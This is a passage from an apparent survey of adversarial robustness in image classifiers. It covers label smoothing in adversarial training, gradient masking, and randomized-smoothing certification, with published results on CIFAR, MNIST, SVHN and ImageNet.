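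Summers and Dinneen's results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, 10-step PGD left their smoothed network with 41.7% accuracy. Smoothing the source network weakened the transfer attack on an undefended target by five points and changed the results for the other targets by less than one point. On CIFAR-100, the same PGD attack left the smoothed network with 0.9% accuracy, and smoothed sources produced stronger transfer attacks than ordinary ones on all five kinds of target, by 1.6 to 5.4 points.

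The cosines also provide evidence of gradient masking in smoothed targets. The average cosine between the gradients of an ordinary source and a smoothed VGG-16 was only 0.014. Two random directions in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.018, so the two gradients were almost unrelated. Yet examples built from the ordinary network's gradients fooled the smoothed target 72.3% of the time, compared with only 46.7% for those built from a smoothed source. The smoothed network's gradient at the clean image is therefore a poor guide to which perturbations will fool it. The two networks' gradients may agree better further along the attack's path, which Zhang and colleagues' measure does not cover.

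They did not test sources trained on noise, but they did test sources trained with a penalty on the gradient of the loss or on the derivatives of the logits. Attacks from these sources succeeded 91% to 98% of the time at 8/255. Weak noise acts much like such a penalty, so it might also produce a good source. But noise also changes the training images, which, according to their explanation, should make the source's gradients less similar to an ordinary target's. The overall effect may depend on the noise level, as it does on the perturbation budget in adversarial training, with mild noise improving a source and strong noise making it worse.

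## Label smoothing within adversarial training

Adversarial training can also use softened labels, which may add to the robustness gained from the adversarial examples. Smoothing all labels equally usually raises or lowers robust accuracy by at most about a point. Softening the labels of some images more than others, or taking soft labels from a second network, has raised the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks by one to five points. But if the training attack takes only a single step, smoothing can raise measured robust accuracy by tens of points without making the network more robust.

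### Why one-hot labels may ask too much

A one-hot label sets the target probability of the correct class to 1, even if an attack has made the image ambiguous. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses this with a two-class linear classifier. If an image lies at distance $d$ on the correct side of the boundary, the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of $1/(1+e^{d})$, and an attack of size $\varepsilon$ reduces $d$ by $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the wrong class's probability rises from 0.27 to 0.45 for a hard image at distance 1, but only from 0.007 to 0.015 for an easy one at distance 5. The target for the correct class is still 1 in both cases, and a flexible network can reach it for the hard image by memorising that image.

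Memorisation may explain robust overfitting, a common problem in adversarial training. Robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025), a CIFAR-10 network's robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108 of 200. Lee and colleagues saw the decline begin when they lowered the learning rate at epoch 100. They measured the difficulty of each training image by how often the network misclassified it during training. When the decline began, robust accuracy started to climb on the 10,000 hardest training images and stayed level on the 10,000 easiest.

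Networks trained with the 5,000 hardest images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on those images, while networks trained without them reached 0%. Part of this gap arises because the images were selected for being ones that networks kept getting wrong. Giving the same images random labels was a better test. Robust accuracy on the test set fell only from 46.1% to 45.7%, and removing the images raised it to 48.8%. The correct labels therefore contributed almost nothing to robustness, but they helped clean accuracy, which fell by more than four points when the labels were random.

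Softer labels could reduce memorisation because the loss no longer rewards complete certainty. Early stopping is a simpler remedy that uses the network weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) note in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that most proposed improvements to adversarial training achieve less than early stopping. A fair test of soft labels therefore compares them with an early-stopped baseline. Wei and colleagues cite a rise in robust accuracy from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10 when the labels come partly from a teacher network. Lee and colleagues tested a similar method combined with weight averaging, and robust accuracy rose only from 51.8% to 53.5%. The larger gain probably includes some accuracy that early stopping would also have preserved.

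### Smoothing every label equally

According to Naseer and colleagues, the *Bag of Tricks* experiments showed that moderate smoothing improves the robustness of adversarially trained networks and excessive smoothing reduces it. Later results suggest that the gain from moderate smoothing is small and unreliable.

Lee and colleagues trained 28-layer WideResNets with and without even smoothing, usually leaving a weight of 0.9 on the correct class. They attacked the networks with adaptive auto attack (A3), which adjusts its starting points during the attack and is different from AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, smoothing changed robust accuracy from 51.8% to 52.0% with PGD-based adversarial training. With TRADES, which adds a robustness penalty to the loss on clean images, it changed robust accuracy from 54.1% to 54.0%. On CIFAR-100 and STL-10, a ten-class photograph dataset, the changes ranged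 from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 0.8.

Stronger smoothing had little effect either. Naseer and colleagues trained networks with half of each label's weight moved to the wrong classes, and tested them with their own guided attack, which takes part of its direction from a second network. They conclude that smoothing this strong can reduce robustness, citing a fall in robust accuracy from 52.8% to 51.9% for TRADES on CIFAR-10. In their five other comparisons, across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the smoothed network did better by 0.3 to 0.9 points. Differences this small are weak evidence of harm or benefit.

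Extra training images often have pseudo-labels, which are another network's guesses. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that smoothing these labels was harmful, but that may not apply to every kind of smoothing. When Lee and colleagues added a million generated images to the training data, softening the labels of the harder ones raised robust accuracy from 57.3% to 57.6%. Softening the labels of the original CIFAR-10 images as well raised it to 57.8%.

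### Mask-AT, a defence built to mislead

The network that Naseer and colleagues had built to mislead PGD came from a training method they call Mask-AT. For each training image, it does the following:

1. Add uniform random noise of up to $\eta\varepsilon$ to every pixel value.
2. Take one FGSM step from there.
3. Clip every pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original.
4. Update the network on the result, using a smoothed label that moves a total weight $\delta$ to the wrong classes.

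The main setting for Mask-AT was $\eta = 6$ and $\delta = 0.75$, with the usual $\varepsilon$ of 8/255. The noise is then so strong that the attack has little effect, which makes Mask-AT closer to noise augmentation than to adversarial training. If the FGSM step is as large as the budget $\varepsilon$, its direction doesn't affect pixel values that the noise has moved by more than $2\varepsilon$, because clipping produces the same value either way. The noise moves two thirds of the pixel values that far.

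An 18-layer residual network trained on FGSM adversarial examples without label smoothing had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Increasing the smoothing parameter $\delta$, with everything else unchanged, raised this accuracy to about 75%. Shafahi and colleagues' networks, trained with smoothing and noise but no adversarial examples, gained accuracy under PGD in much the same way. When Naseer and colleagues trained with a ten-step attack instead of FGSM, the gradient masking largely disappeared.

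They then compared WideResNets trained with smoothed labels, using 100-step PGD on cross-entropy, 100-step PGD on the logit margin, and 50 steps of their guided attack:

| Dataset | Training | PGD | PGD on margin | Guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 46.8% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mask-AT | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 25.6% | 23.6% | 23.4% |
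| CIFAR-100 | Mask-AT | 39.5% | 25.2% | 1.6% |
| SVHN | Adversarial training | 51.3% | 47.0% | 46.3% |
| SVHN | Mask-AT | 52.6% | 46.6% | 34.4% |

The guided attack's loss has two parts. One rewards changes that turn the target's logits away from those for the clean image and towards the second network's logits for the attacked image. The other is a cross-entropy computed after multiplying each of the target's logits by the second network's logit for the same class.

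Two published defences, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Vertex Mixup, also combine strong smoothing with training that Naseer and colleagues class as single-step. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy was 68.6% and 70.4% under 100-step PGD, but 40.9% and 46.4% under the guided attack. On CIFAR-100, both had less than 2% accuracy under the guided attack.

Wang and Zhang's *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019) similarly perturbs both the label and the image, and uses a one-step attack to keep training fast. When Croce and Hein tested the CIFAR-10 network in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness* (2020), its accuracy under AutoAttack was about 29%, roughly half of what Wang and Zhang had reported. Multi-step adversarial training without smoothing usually achieves well above 29%.

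To tell a genuine gain from masking, an evaluator can train the same network with and without soft labels and compare the two under several attacks. A genuine gain should be about as large under the strongest attack as under PGD. On CIFAR-10, Mask-AT beats adversarial training by 26 points under PGD but trails it by 15 under the strongest attack. The evaluator can also use more attack steps during training, which should weaken any masking that depends on a weak training attack. Testing on CIFAR-100 helps too, because the accuracy that masking had produced almost disappeared there.

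### Softer labels for harder images

Even smoothing softens the labels of easy images, which the network can classify confidently even under attack. Lee and colleagues found that this is counterproductive. Smoothing only the hardest images improved robust accuracy, while smoothing only the easiest reduced it. Their method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), therefore sets the strength for each image separately:

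1. Train adversarially for 90 epochs, and count how often the network misclassifies the clean version of each training image.
2. Rescale the counts so that the easiest image has a difficulty $d_i$ of 0 and the hardest a difficulty of 1.
3. Give the correct class of image $i$ a weight of $1 - (1-\lambda)\,d_i$, and divide the rest equally among the other classes.
4. Continue adversarial training with the new labels, to epoch 110 in the main experiments.

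On CIFAR-10 they set $\lambda = 0.5$, so the hardest image's correct class had a weight of 0.5 and each wrong class about 0.056. The average weight of the correct class was 0.90, the same as in their tests of even smoothing, which makes the comparison a fair one. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 under A3:

| Dataset | Adversarial training | One-hot labels | Even smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
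| CIFAR-10 | PGD-based | 51.8% | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 54.1% | 54.0% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-based | 27.4% | 27.7% | 29.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 28.1% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| STL-10 | PGD-based | 33.1% | 32.1% | 34.8% |
| STL-10 | TRADES | 33.2% | 34.0% | 36.1% |
| SVHN | PGD-based | 35.2% | 38.4% | 42.0% |
| SVHN | TRADES | 47.5% | 46.4% | 49.1% |

The gain on CIFAR-10 looks genuine. With PGD-based training, it was 2.0 points under PGD, 2.2 under A3 and 2.1 under an ensemble that includes Margin Decomposition, the attack that had reduced Ma and colleagues' smoothed network to 0%. Under RayS, which needs only the predicted class, the gain was 1.0 point. Lee and colleagues did not report standard AutoAttack scores for this comparison, but a gain that came from masking would be unlikely to appear under such varied attacks.

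The largest gain in the table, on SVHN, is the least trustworthy. Accuracy under PGD rose by almost 24 points, from 52.9% to 76.5%, but accuracy under A3 rose by only seven. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles gradient masking. They consider the seven-point gain genuine because A3 should work despite masking, but a stronger attack might still reduce it. The smoothing was also extreme, since with $\lambda = 0.1$ the labels for the hardest images gave all ten classes equal weight.

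Much of the benefit of soft labels may come from learning less from hard images rather than from the softness itself. When Lee and colleagues kept one-hot labels but gave hard images less weight in the loss, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 51.8% to 53.2%, more than half of the gain from DPLS. Soft labels preserved clean accuracy better, at 87.1% compared with 86.1%. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy to 84.7%.

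Lee and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, the best weight for the correct class is proportional to the strength of the image's robust features, which are the features that an attack within the budget cannot reverse. The model assumes that the hardest images have no robust features and that a network can fit these images only by memorising them. The proof explains why DPLS should work if these assumptions hold, but the evidence for them has to come from the experiments.

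### Features that several classes share

Wei and colleagues explain the benefit of soft labels differently. A network may recognise both automobiles and trucks partly by their wheels. Wheels help separate an automobile from a cat or a ship, even under attack, but they also raise the logit for "truck". Early in adversarial training the loss is high, and shared features reduce it. Later, most of the remaining loss may come from the probability on "truck", so training can lower it further by making the network rely on features that only automobiles have instead of wheels. The network then has fewer features to use when an attacker changes some of them.

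To measure this, they write the logit of class $i$ as a sum over the features $g_j(x)$ that feed into it, and list the separate contributions:

$$A_i(x) = \big(g_1(x)W_{i1},\; \dots,\; g_n(x)W_{in}\big)$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $j$ for class $i$. They average these lists over the attacked test images of each class and compute the cosine similarity between every pair of classes. The sum of the positive similarities measures how much the network relies on shared features. This sum rose until the network reached its best robust accuracy, then fell as robust overfitting set in. It fell more with larger training budgets, which also cause more overfitting. With soft labels from a teacher, the sum hardly changed between the best epoch and the last.

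These results show that shared features and robust accuracy decline together, but not that one causes the other. The shared-features explanation also fits a teacher's labels much better than ordinary label smoothing. A robust teacher can assign an image of an automobile a 15% probability of "truck" and almost none of "frog", so using wheels, which automobiles and trucks share, can still reduce the network's loss. Uniform smoothing gives "truck" and "frog" the same weight, so a feature that raises only one of them still adds to the loss. This may be why uniform smoothing achieves so little in adversarial training. But DPLS also divides the removed weight equally among the wrong classes, and it improves robustness, so shared features can't be the whole explanation.

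### Sharper labels for harder classes

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, adjust the softness of labels to help the weakest classes. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, they first moved 20% of the label's weight to the wrong classes for every image. They then moved only 5% for images from hard classes and 35% for images from easy ones. In the two hardest classes, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average across all classes stayed at about 52%.

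Their full method, anti-bias soft-label distillation, takes its labels from a larger, adversarially trained teacher and controls their softness with a temperature for each class. Suppose the teacher gives an image 70% for "cat", 20% for "dog" and 10% for "deer" at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 these become 91%, 7% and 2%, and at 2 they become 52%, 28% and 20%. After each epoch, the method compares the student network's loss on each class, $R_k$, with the average over classes, $\bar R$, and updates the temperature:

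$$\tau_k \leftarrow \tau_k - 0.1\,\frac{R_k - \bar R}{\max_j |R_j - \bar R|}$$

Classes with above-average loss get sharper labels, which give the student a stronger training signal for those classes. The method uses separate temperatures for clean and attacked images, normally between 0.5 and 5.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255. RSLAD, an earlier method, also trains the student on a teacher's soft labels but doesn't adjust them by class.

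| Training | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-based adversarial training | 46.4% | 16.8% |
| TRADES | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| RSLAD | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| Anti-bias soft-label distillation | 50.3% | 31.0% |

Compared with RSLAD, adjusting the temperatures by class raised accuracy in the worst class by 5.5 points and lowered average accuracy by one point. On CIFAR-100, accuracy in the worst tenth of the classes rose from 3.7% to 5.6%, and average accuracy again fell by about one point.

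This approach seems to contradict DPLS, which gives hard images softer labels. The two methods have different aims, since Lee and colleagues wanted to improve average robustness, but DPLS also helped the harder classes. It raised robust accuracy under A3 from 36.0% to 39.4% on the five CIFAR-10 classes that contain most of the hard images, and from 67.6% to 68.7% on the other five. Softer labels therefore don't necessarily weaken a hard class. It may matter more which images within the class get them, and combining the two methods could test this.

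### Gains compared with adversarial training itself

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised a small network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 46.4%, and RSLAD added a further 4.8 points, about a tenth as much. Softer labels are not the only possible source of those 4.8 points, because the teacher in RSLAD is a larger network that has already learned robust features. Training the small network with TRADES, the method used to train the teacher, gave 48.2%, only about three points less than RSLAD.

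DPLS needs no teacher. It gained 2.2 points over PGD-based training on CIFAR-10, but the gain shrinks when the underlying training method is stronger. It added 1.1 points to TRADES. When Lee and colleagues added it to adversarial weight perturbation, which also trains the network to withstand small changes to its weights, robust accuracy rose from 55.5% to 56.1%. Ordinary training choices can have larger effects than these. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay, the setting that controls how strongly training shrinks the network's weights, could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. A gain of one or two points from soft labels is therefore convincing only if the baseline uses the same settings and is stopped at its own best point.

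## Noise at test time: randomized smoothing and proved robustness

Testing a classifier with attacks gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, while randomized smoothing gives a lower bound that holds against every attack within a stated L2 distance. Randomized smoothing adds noise to test images as well as training images. The network classifies many noisy copies of each test image, and the class with the most votes is the answer. If the winning margin is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the image below a certain size can alter the answer.

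Lecuyer and colleagues proposed this as a provable defence called PixelDP. They derived their guarantee from differential privacy, which limits how much a computation's output can depend on any one part of its input, and used it to train the first ImageNet classifier with proved robustness. Their bound was looser than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the largest L2 guarantee that the vote shares alone can support.

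### From votes to a guaranteed radius

Let $f(x)$ be the class that the network gives to a single image. The voting classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+n) = c\big), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If one class wins a share $p > \frac{1}{2}$ of the noisy copies of $x$, then $g$ gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

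where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal's cumulative distribution function. Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Train the network on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the test image and take the most common class as the candidate.
3. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
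4. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on $p$, chosen so that it exceeds the true share at most 0.1% of the time.
5. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius $R$ computed from the bound. Otherwise abstain.

Step 3 needs fresh copies because the class that wins a small sample may have won by chance, so reusing the same votes would overstate $p$.

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a bound of $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.33 \approx 0.58$. Raising the bound to 0.999 increases the radius only to 0.77. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies proves only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to $3.81\sigma$, or 0.95. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to 1.09, so a much larger radius requires stronger noise.

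With more than two classes, the full theorem gives $R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $p_A$ is a lower bound on the top class's share of the votes and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Cohen and colleagues set $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which gives the simpler formula. This reduces the certified radius only slightly, because the remaining votes usually go to a single other class.

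### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose an attacker moves the image by $\delta$. The noisy copies now come from a cloud of the same shape, centred on the moved image. The two clouds overlap, which limits how much the votes can change. Given the winning class's share $p$ of the old cloud, we can therefore calculate the smallest share it can have of the new one.

The probability density at a point $z$ is higher in the new cloud than in the old one by a factor of

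$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta^\top (z - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This factor depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst possible network makes its errors where the factor is largest, because errors there cover a small share of the old cloud but a large share of the new one. Its decision boundary is therefore flat and perpendicular to $\delta$. The same reasoning underlies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from.

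For the winner to have a share $p$ of the old cloud, this flat boundary must lie at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original image. The attacker's move brings the centre closer to it by $\|\delta\|_2$, so the winner's new share is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, a move of 0.5 leaves the winner with at least 63% of the votes. Every other network does at least as well as the worst one, so the proof needs no assumption about the network's architecture or training.

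The same formula gives the distance to the boundary for a noise-trained network that classifies each image once only if the boundary is flat. It holds for the voting classifier whatever the shape of the network's boundary, because a flat boundary is the worst case. If an attacker moves the image into a thin spike of misclassified images, a single pass gives the wrong answer, but almost none of the noisy copies land in the spike, so the vote hardly changes. Training on noise and then classifying each image once therefore provides no guarantee, even if the correct class would get 99% of the votes.

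The guarantee can also be far too conservative. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which the vote has the same winner everywhere, yet the certified radius at one point can be made arbitrarily close to zero. The radius is small because the winner has only slightly more than half of the votes at that point, and the vote share does not show that the errors are placed where they never change the winner.

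### Noise training with and without the vote

In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) tested how much the vote adds to noise training. They measured the accuracy of noise-trained networks under L2 attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a dataset of German traffic signs, both with a vote over 10,000 noisy copies and with a single pass. The two methods had comparable robust accuracy, especially at small noise levels, and on some datasets their accuracy curves almost overlapped. Voting worked badly with networks trained only on clean images, whose accuracy fell sharply at much lower noise levels than that of noise-trained networks.

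The attacks do not support a firm conclusion. Gao and colleagues used ordinary PGD against the single pass and 20 steps of SmoothAdv against the vote. SmoothAdv is a version of PGD that follows the gradient of the network's average output over several noisy copies of the input. Either attack may have missed adversarial examples, so both figures are upper bounds. The single-pass figure could be much too high, as the figure for logit squeezing with noise was until Mosbach and colleagues tuned the attack. The vote's figure may also be too high, because SmoothAdv estimates the gradient from a limited number of copies, but only the vote has a certified value that its accuracy cannot fall below.

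It is still plausible that the vote and the single pass are similarly robust at small noise levels. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the noisy copies become identical to the image and the vote becomes a single pass. Cohen and colleagues also prove that for a linear classifier with two classes, the vote and the single pass agree at every noise level. The vote can therefore change little where the boundary is nearly flat over the distance the noise covers, and its main benefit there is the proof of robustness. A better test would attack the single pass with AutoAttack and the vote with several adapted attacks, and compare both with the certified accuracy.

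### Certified and clean accuracy by noise level

Certified accuracy at a radius $r$ is the share of test images that the procedure classifies correctly and certifies to at least that radius. Abstentions count as errors. Cohen and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer residual network, trained with the same $\sigma$ that they used for voting:

| $\sigma$ | Clean | $r = 0.25$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.75$ | $r = 1.0$ | $r = 1.5$ |
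|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros are at radii too large to certify with 100,000 copies. Stronger noise allows larger radii but lowers clean accuracy, which is around 95% for an ordinarily trained network. At $\sigma = 1$, the noise's standard deviation equals the full range from black to white, and the vote classifies fewer than half of the clean images correctly.

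Voting recovers some of the accuracy that a network loses on noisy images. Ford and colleagues' network classified 62% of single noisy copies correctly at $\sigma = 0.25$, while the vote here was right for 77% of images. The networks differ, but voting should raise accuracy because the vote is correct whenever the right class is the most common prediction, even if the network classifies only half of the copies correctly.

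Noise lowers accuracy most on small images. Averaging each 2×2 block of pixels halves the noise, so an image with twice the resolution in each direction can tolerate twice the $\sigma$ for the same accuracy, which doubles the certified radius. On ImageNet, whose images are much larger, the best network certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and had 67% clean accuracy, even though the task has 1,000 classes.

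Gao and colleagues suggest that noise also reduces accuracy by making some classifiers impossible. In their model, each training image spreads its label over its surroundings in the shape of the noise distribution. Above a critical noise level, an image whose neighbours all have a different label is outweighed even at its own position, so no classifier in the model can reproduce the training labels. Similarly, in a one-dimensional vote, a class that occupies only an interval of half-width $w$, surrounded by another class, loses even at the centre of the interval when $w$ is below about $0.67\sigma$.

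To test this on real networks, Gao and colleagues gave MNIST images random labels. Without noise, the network learned all the training labels, but its training accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased. Noise therefore limits what a network can fit. The experiment is weaker evidence about the accuracy lost on real labels, because images that lie close together usually belong to the same class.

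### The L2 guarantee and the usual L-infinity budget

To cover the whole of the usual L-infinity box on CIFAR-10, a certificate needs a radius of 1.74, the distance to the box's corners. The vote share that this takes depends strongly on the noise:

| $\sigma$ | Share of votes needed | Largest radius with 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | all but 2 in a trillion | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 99.975% | 1.91 |
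| 1.00 | 95.9% | 3.81 |

At $\sigma = 0.5$, the confidence bound stays high enough only if the winning class loses at most ten of the 100,000 votes. This condition is much easier to meet at $\sigma = 1$, but only for the minority of images that the network still classifies correctly. On MNIST, where the corners of the box are 8.4 away from the image, certifying the whole box would require $\sigma \geq 2.2$ even with a unanimous vote.

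An image without such a certificate may still be safe within the box, because a ball that reaches the corners also contains many images far outside the box. Using L2 certificates to prove L-infinity robustness therefore requires proving more than is needed.

### Training for a better vote

Cohen and colleagues trained on plain Gaussian noise, and researchers have since found ways to certify more images with the same network size. Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, treat images differently according to how well the network classifies them in noise. For each training image, their method (CAT-RS) does the following:

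1. Draw four noisy copies and record the share $\hat p$ that the network classifies correctly.
2. Draw a number $K$ from the binomial distribution with four trials and success probability $\hat p$.
3. Train on the $K$ copies with the lowest loss, or on the single easiest copy if $K = 0$.
4. If $K = 4$, also use PGD to search around each copy for the noise that most disturbs the network's output, and train on the worst case.

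Step 3 lets the network ignore some noisy copies of difficult images, which it could otherwise fit only by memorising the noise. Step 4 addresses the opposite problem with easy images, where random draws rarely hit the few remaining errors.

The worst-case search also uses soft labels, which are the vote shares from a second noise-trained network over 10,000 noisy copies of the image. Jeong and colleagues found that these worked better than one-hot labels. They attribute this to soft labels setting a finite target for the log-probabilities, which lets the network make its logits more consistent across noisy copies.

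They compared CAT-RS on CIFAR-10 with plain noise training and with SmoothAdv used as a training method, in which the network trains on the attack's adversarial examples:

| $\sigma$ | Training | Clean | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1.0$ | $r = 1.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Noise | 76.6% | 42.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 73.4% | 57.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | CAT-RS | 76.3% | 58.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
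| 0.50 | Noise | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.50 | SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 12.9% |
| 0.50 | CAT-RS | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| 1.00 | Noise | 47.1% | 33.8% | 22.1% | 9.7% |
| 1.00 | SmoothAdv | 43.7% | 36.9% | 30.5% | 21.4% |
| 1.00 | CAT-RS | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 22.0% |

At $\sigma = 0.25$, CAT-RS certified a share of images 17 percentage points higher than plain noise training did at a radius of 0.5, with almost the same clean accuracy. MACER, which adds an approximation of the certified radius to the training objective, beat plain noise training on both measures, with 55.8% of images certified at that radius and 79.5% clean accuracy. Some of the accuracy lost with plain noise training is therefore avoidable. At higher noise levels, CAT-RS certified larger radii but lost three or four points of clean accuracy.

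The last column covers the usual L-infinity box, since its radius of 1.75 is just above the 1.74 needed to contain the box. The best certified accuracy there is 22.0%, from a network with 43.2% clean accuracy. Adversarially trained networks often keep 45% to 50% accuracy under strong attacks at 8/255. These figures are not directly comparable, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, but the proof clearly requires giving up a lot of clean accuracy.

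Jeong and colleagues also tested MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using a small convolutional network:

| Dataset | $\sigma$ | Training | Clean | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1.5$ | $r = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.50 | Noise | 99.2% | 96.8% | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | 0.50 | CAT-RS | 98.6% | 97.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | 1.00 | Noise | 96.3% | 91.4% | 59.4% | 10.9% |
| MNIST | 1.00 | CAT-RS | 93.2% | 87.2% | 64.0% | 30.0% |
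| Fashion-MNIST | 0.50 | Noise | 86.2% | 73.2% | 35.0% | 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.50 | CAT-RS | 82.5% | 76.2% | 56.7% | 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.00 | Noise | 79.0% | 68.6% | 43.1% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.00 | CAT-RS | 73.8% | 68.0% | 52.9% | 31.7% |

Noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ barely reduces clean accuracy on MNIST, and the loss on Fashion-MNIST is between those on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At $\sigma = 1$ on MNIST, the share of images certified by CAT-RS was four percentage points lower than with plain noise training at a radius of 0.5, but 19 points higher at 2.5. CAT-RS increased the average certified radius, but very large radii on easy images can offset losses on difficult ones in that average.

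These methods lose much of noise augmentation's computational advantage. With four noisy copies and four search steps, CAT-RS's worst-case search alone takes 16 forward and backward passes per training image, compared with one for a plain noisy copy.

The theorem holds for any $f$, so researchers can also put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, which then classifies a cleaned version of each noisy copy. Diffusion models suit this task because they generate images by removing Gaussian noise step by step. Later work has used them as denoisers, so the 2022 figures are probably no longer the best.

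### Inference time and abstentions

Certifying one image takes 100,000 passes through the network. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours.

Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. A statistical test checks whether the leading class is far enough ahead of the runner-up, and the classifier abstains if it isn't. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$ and an error rate of at most 0.1% for the test, the results were:

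| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

With 100 noisy copies of each image, a prediction took 0.15 seconds. Using fewer copies made the classifier abstain more often, but mostly on images it would have misclassified with more copies, so accuracy fell by only four points.

Abstentions are a bigger problem under attack. The certified radius guarantees which class would win an unlimited vote, but not that it would win clearly. In the earlier example with $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, an attacker who moves the image by 0.57, just inside the radius of 0.58, could reduce the winner's share to about 52%. With 100 copies, the classifier would then almost always abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that a variant of the theorem could certify a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a set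 margin.

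## What the methods cost in clean accuracy

Voting over noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.25$ leaves a CIFAR-10 network with about 77% clean accuracy, but it also provides a proof of robustness. Label smoothing and noise augmentation reduce clean accuracy much less. Even strong label smoothing usually lowers it by less than one percentage point on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Noise augmentation lowers it by almost nothing on MNIST and by several points on CIFAR-10. Whether either loss is worthwhile depends on the robustness gained, which is close to zero for label smoothing alone.

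### Measured accuracy by dataset

On MNIST, every method leaves clean accuracy above 98%:

| Training | $\alpha$ | $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 99.73% | Fu and colleagues |
| Label smoothing | – | 0 | 99.11% | Fu and colleagues |
| Label smoothing | 0.2 | 0 | 99.36% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Label smoothing | 0.95 | 0 | 99.21% | Shafahi and colleagues |
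| Noise | 0 | 0.3 | 99.42% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Noise | 0 | 0.5 | 99.23% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Noise | 0 | 0.7 | 99.08% | Shafahi and colleagues |
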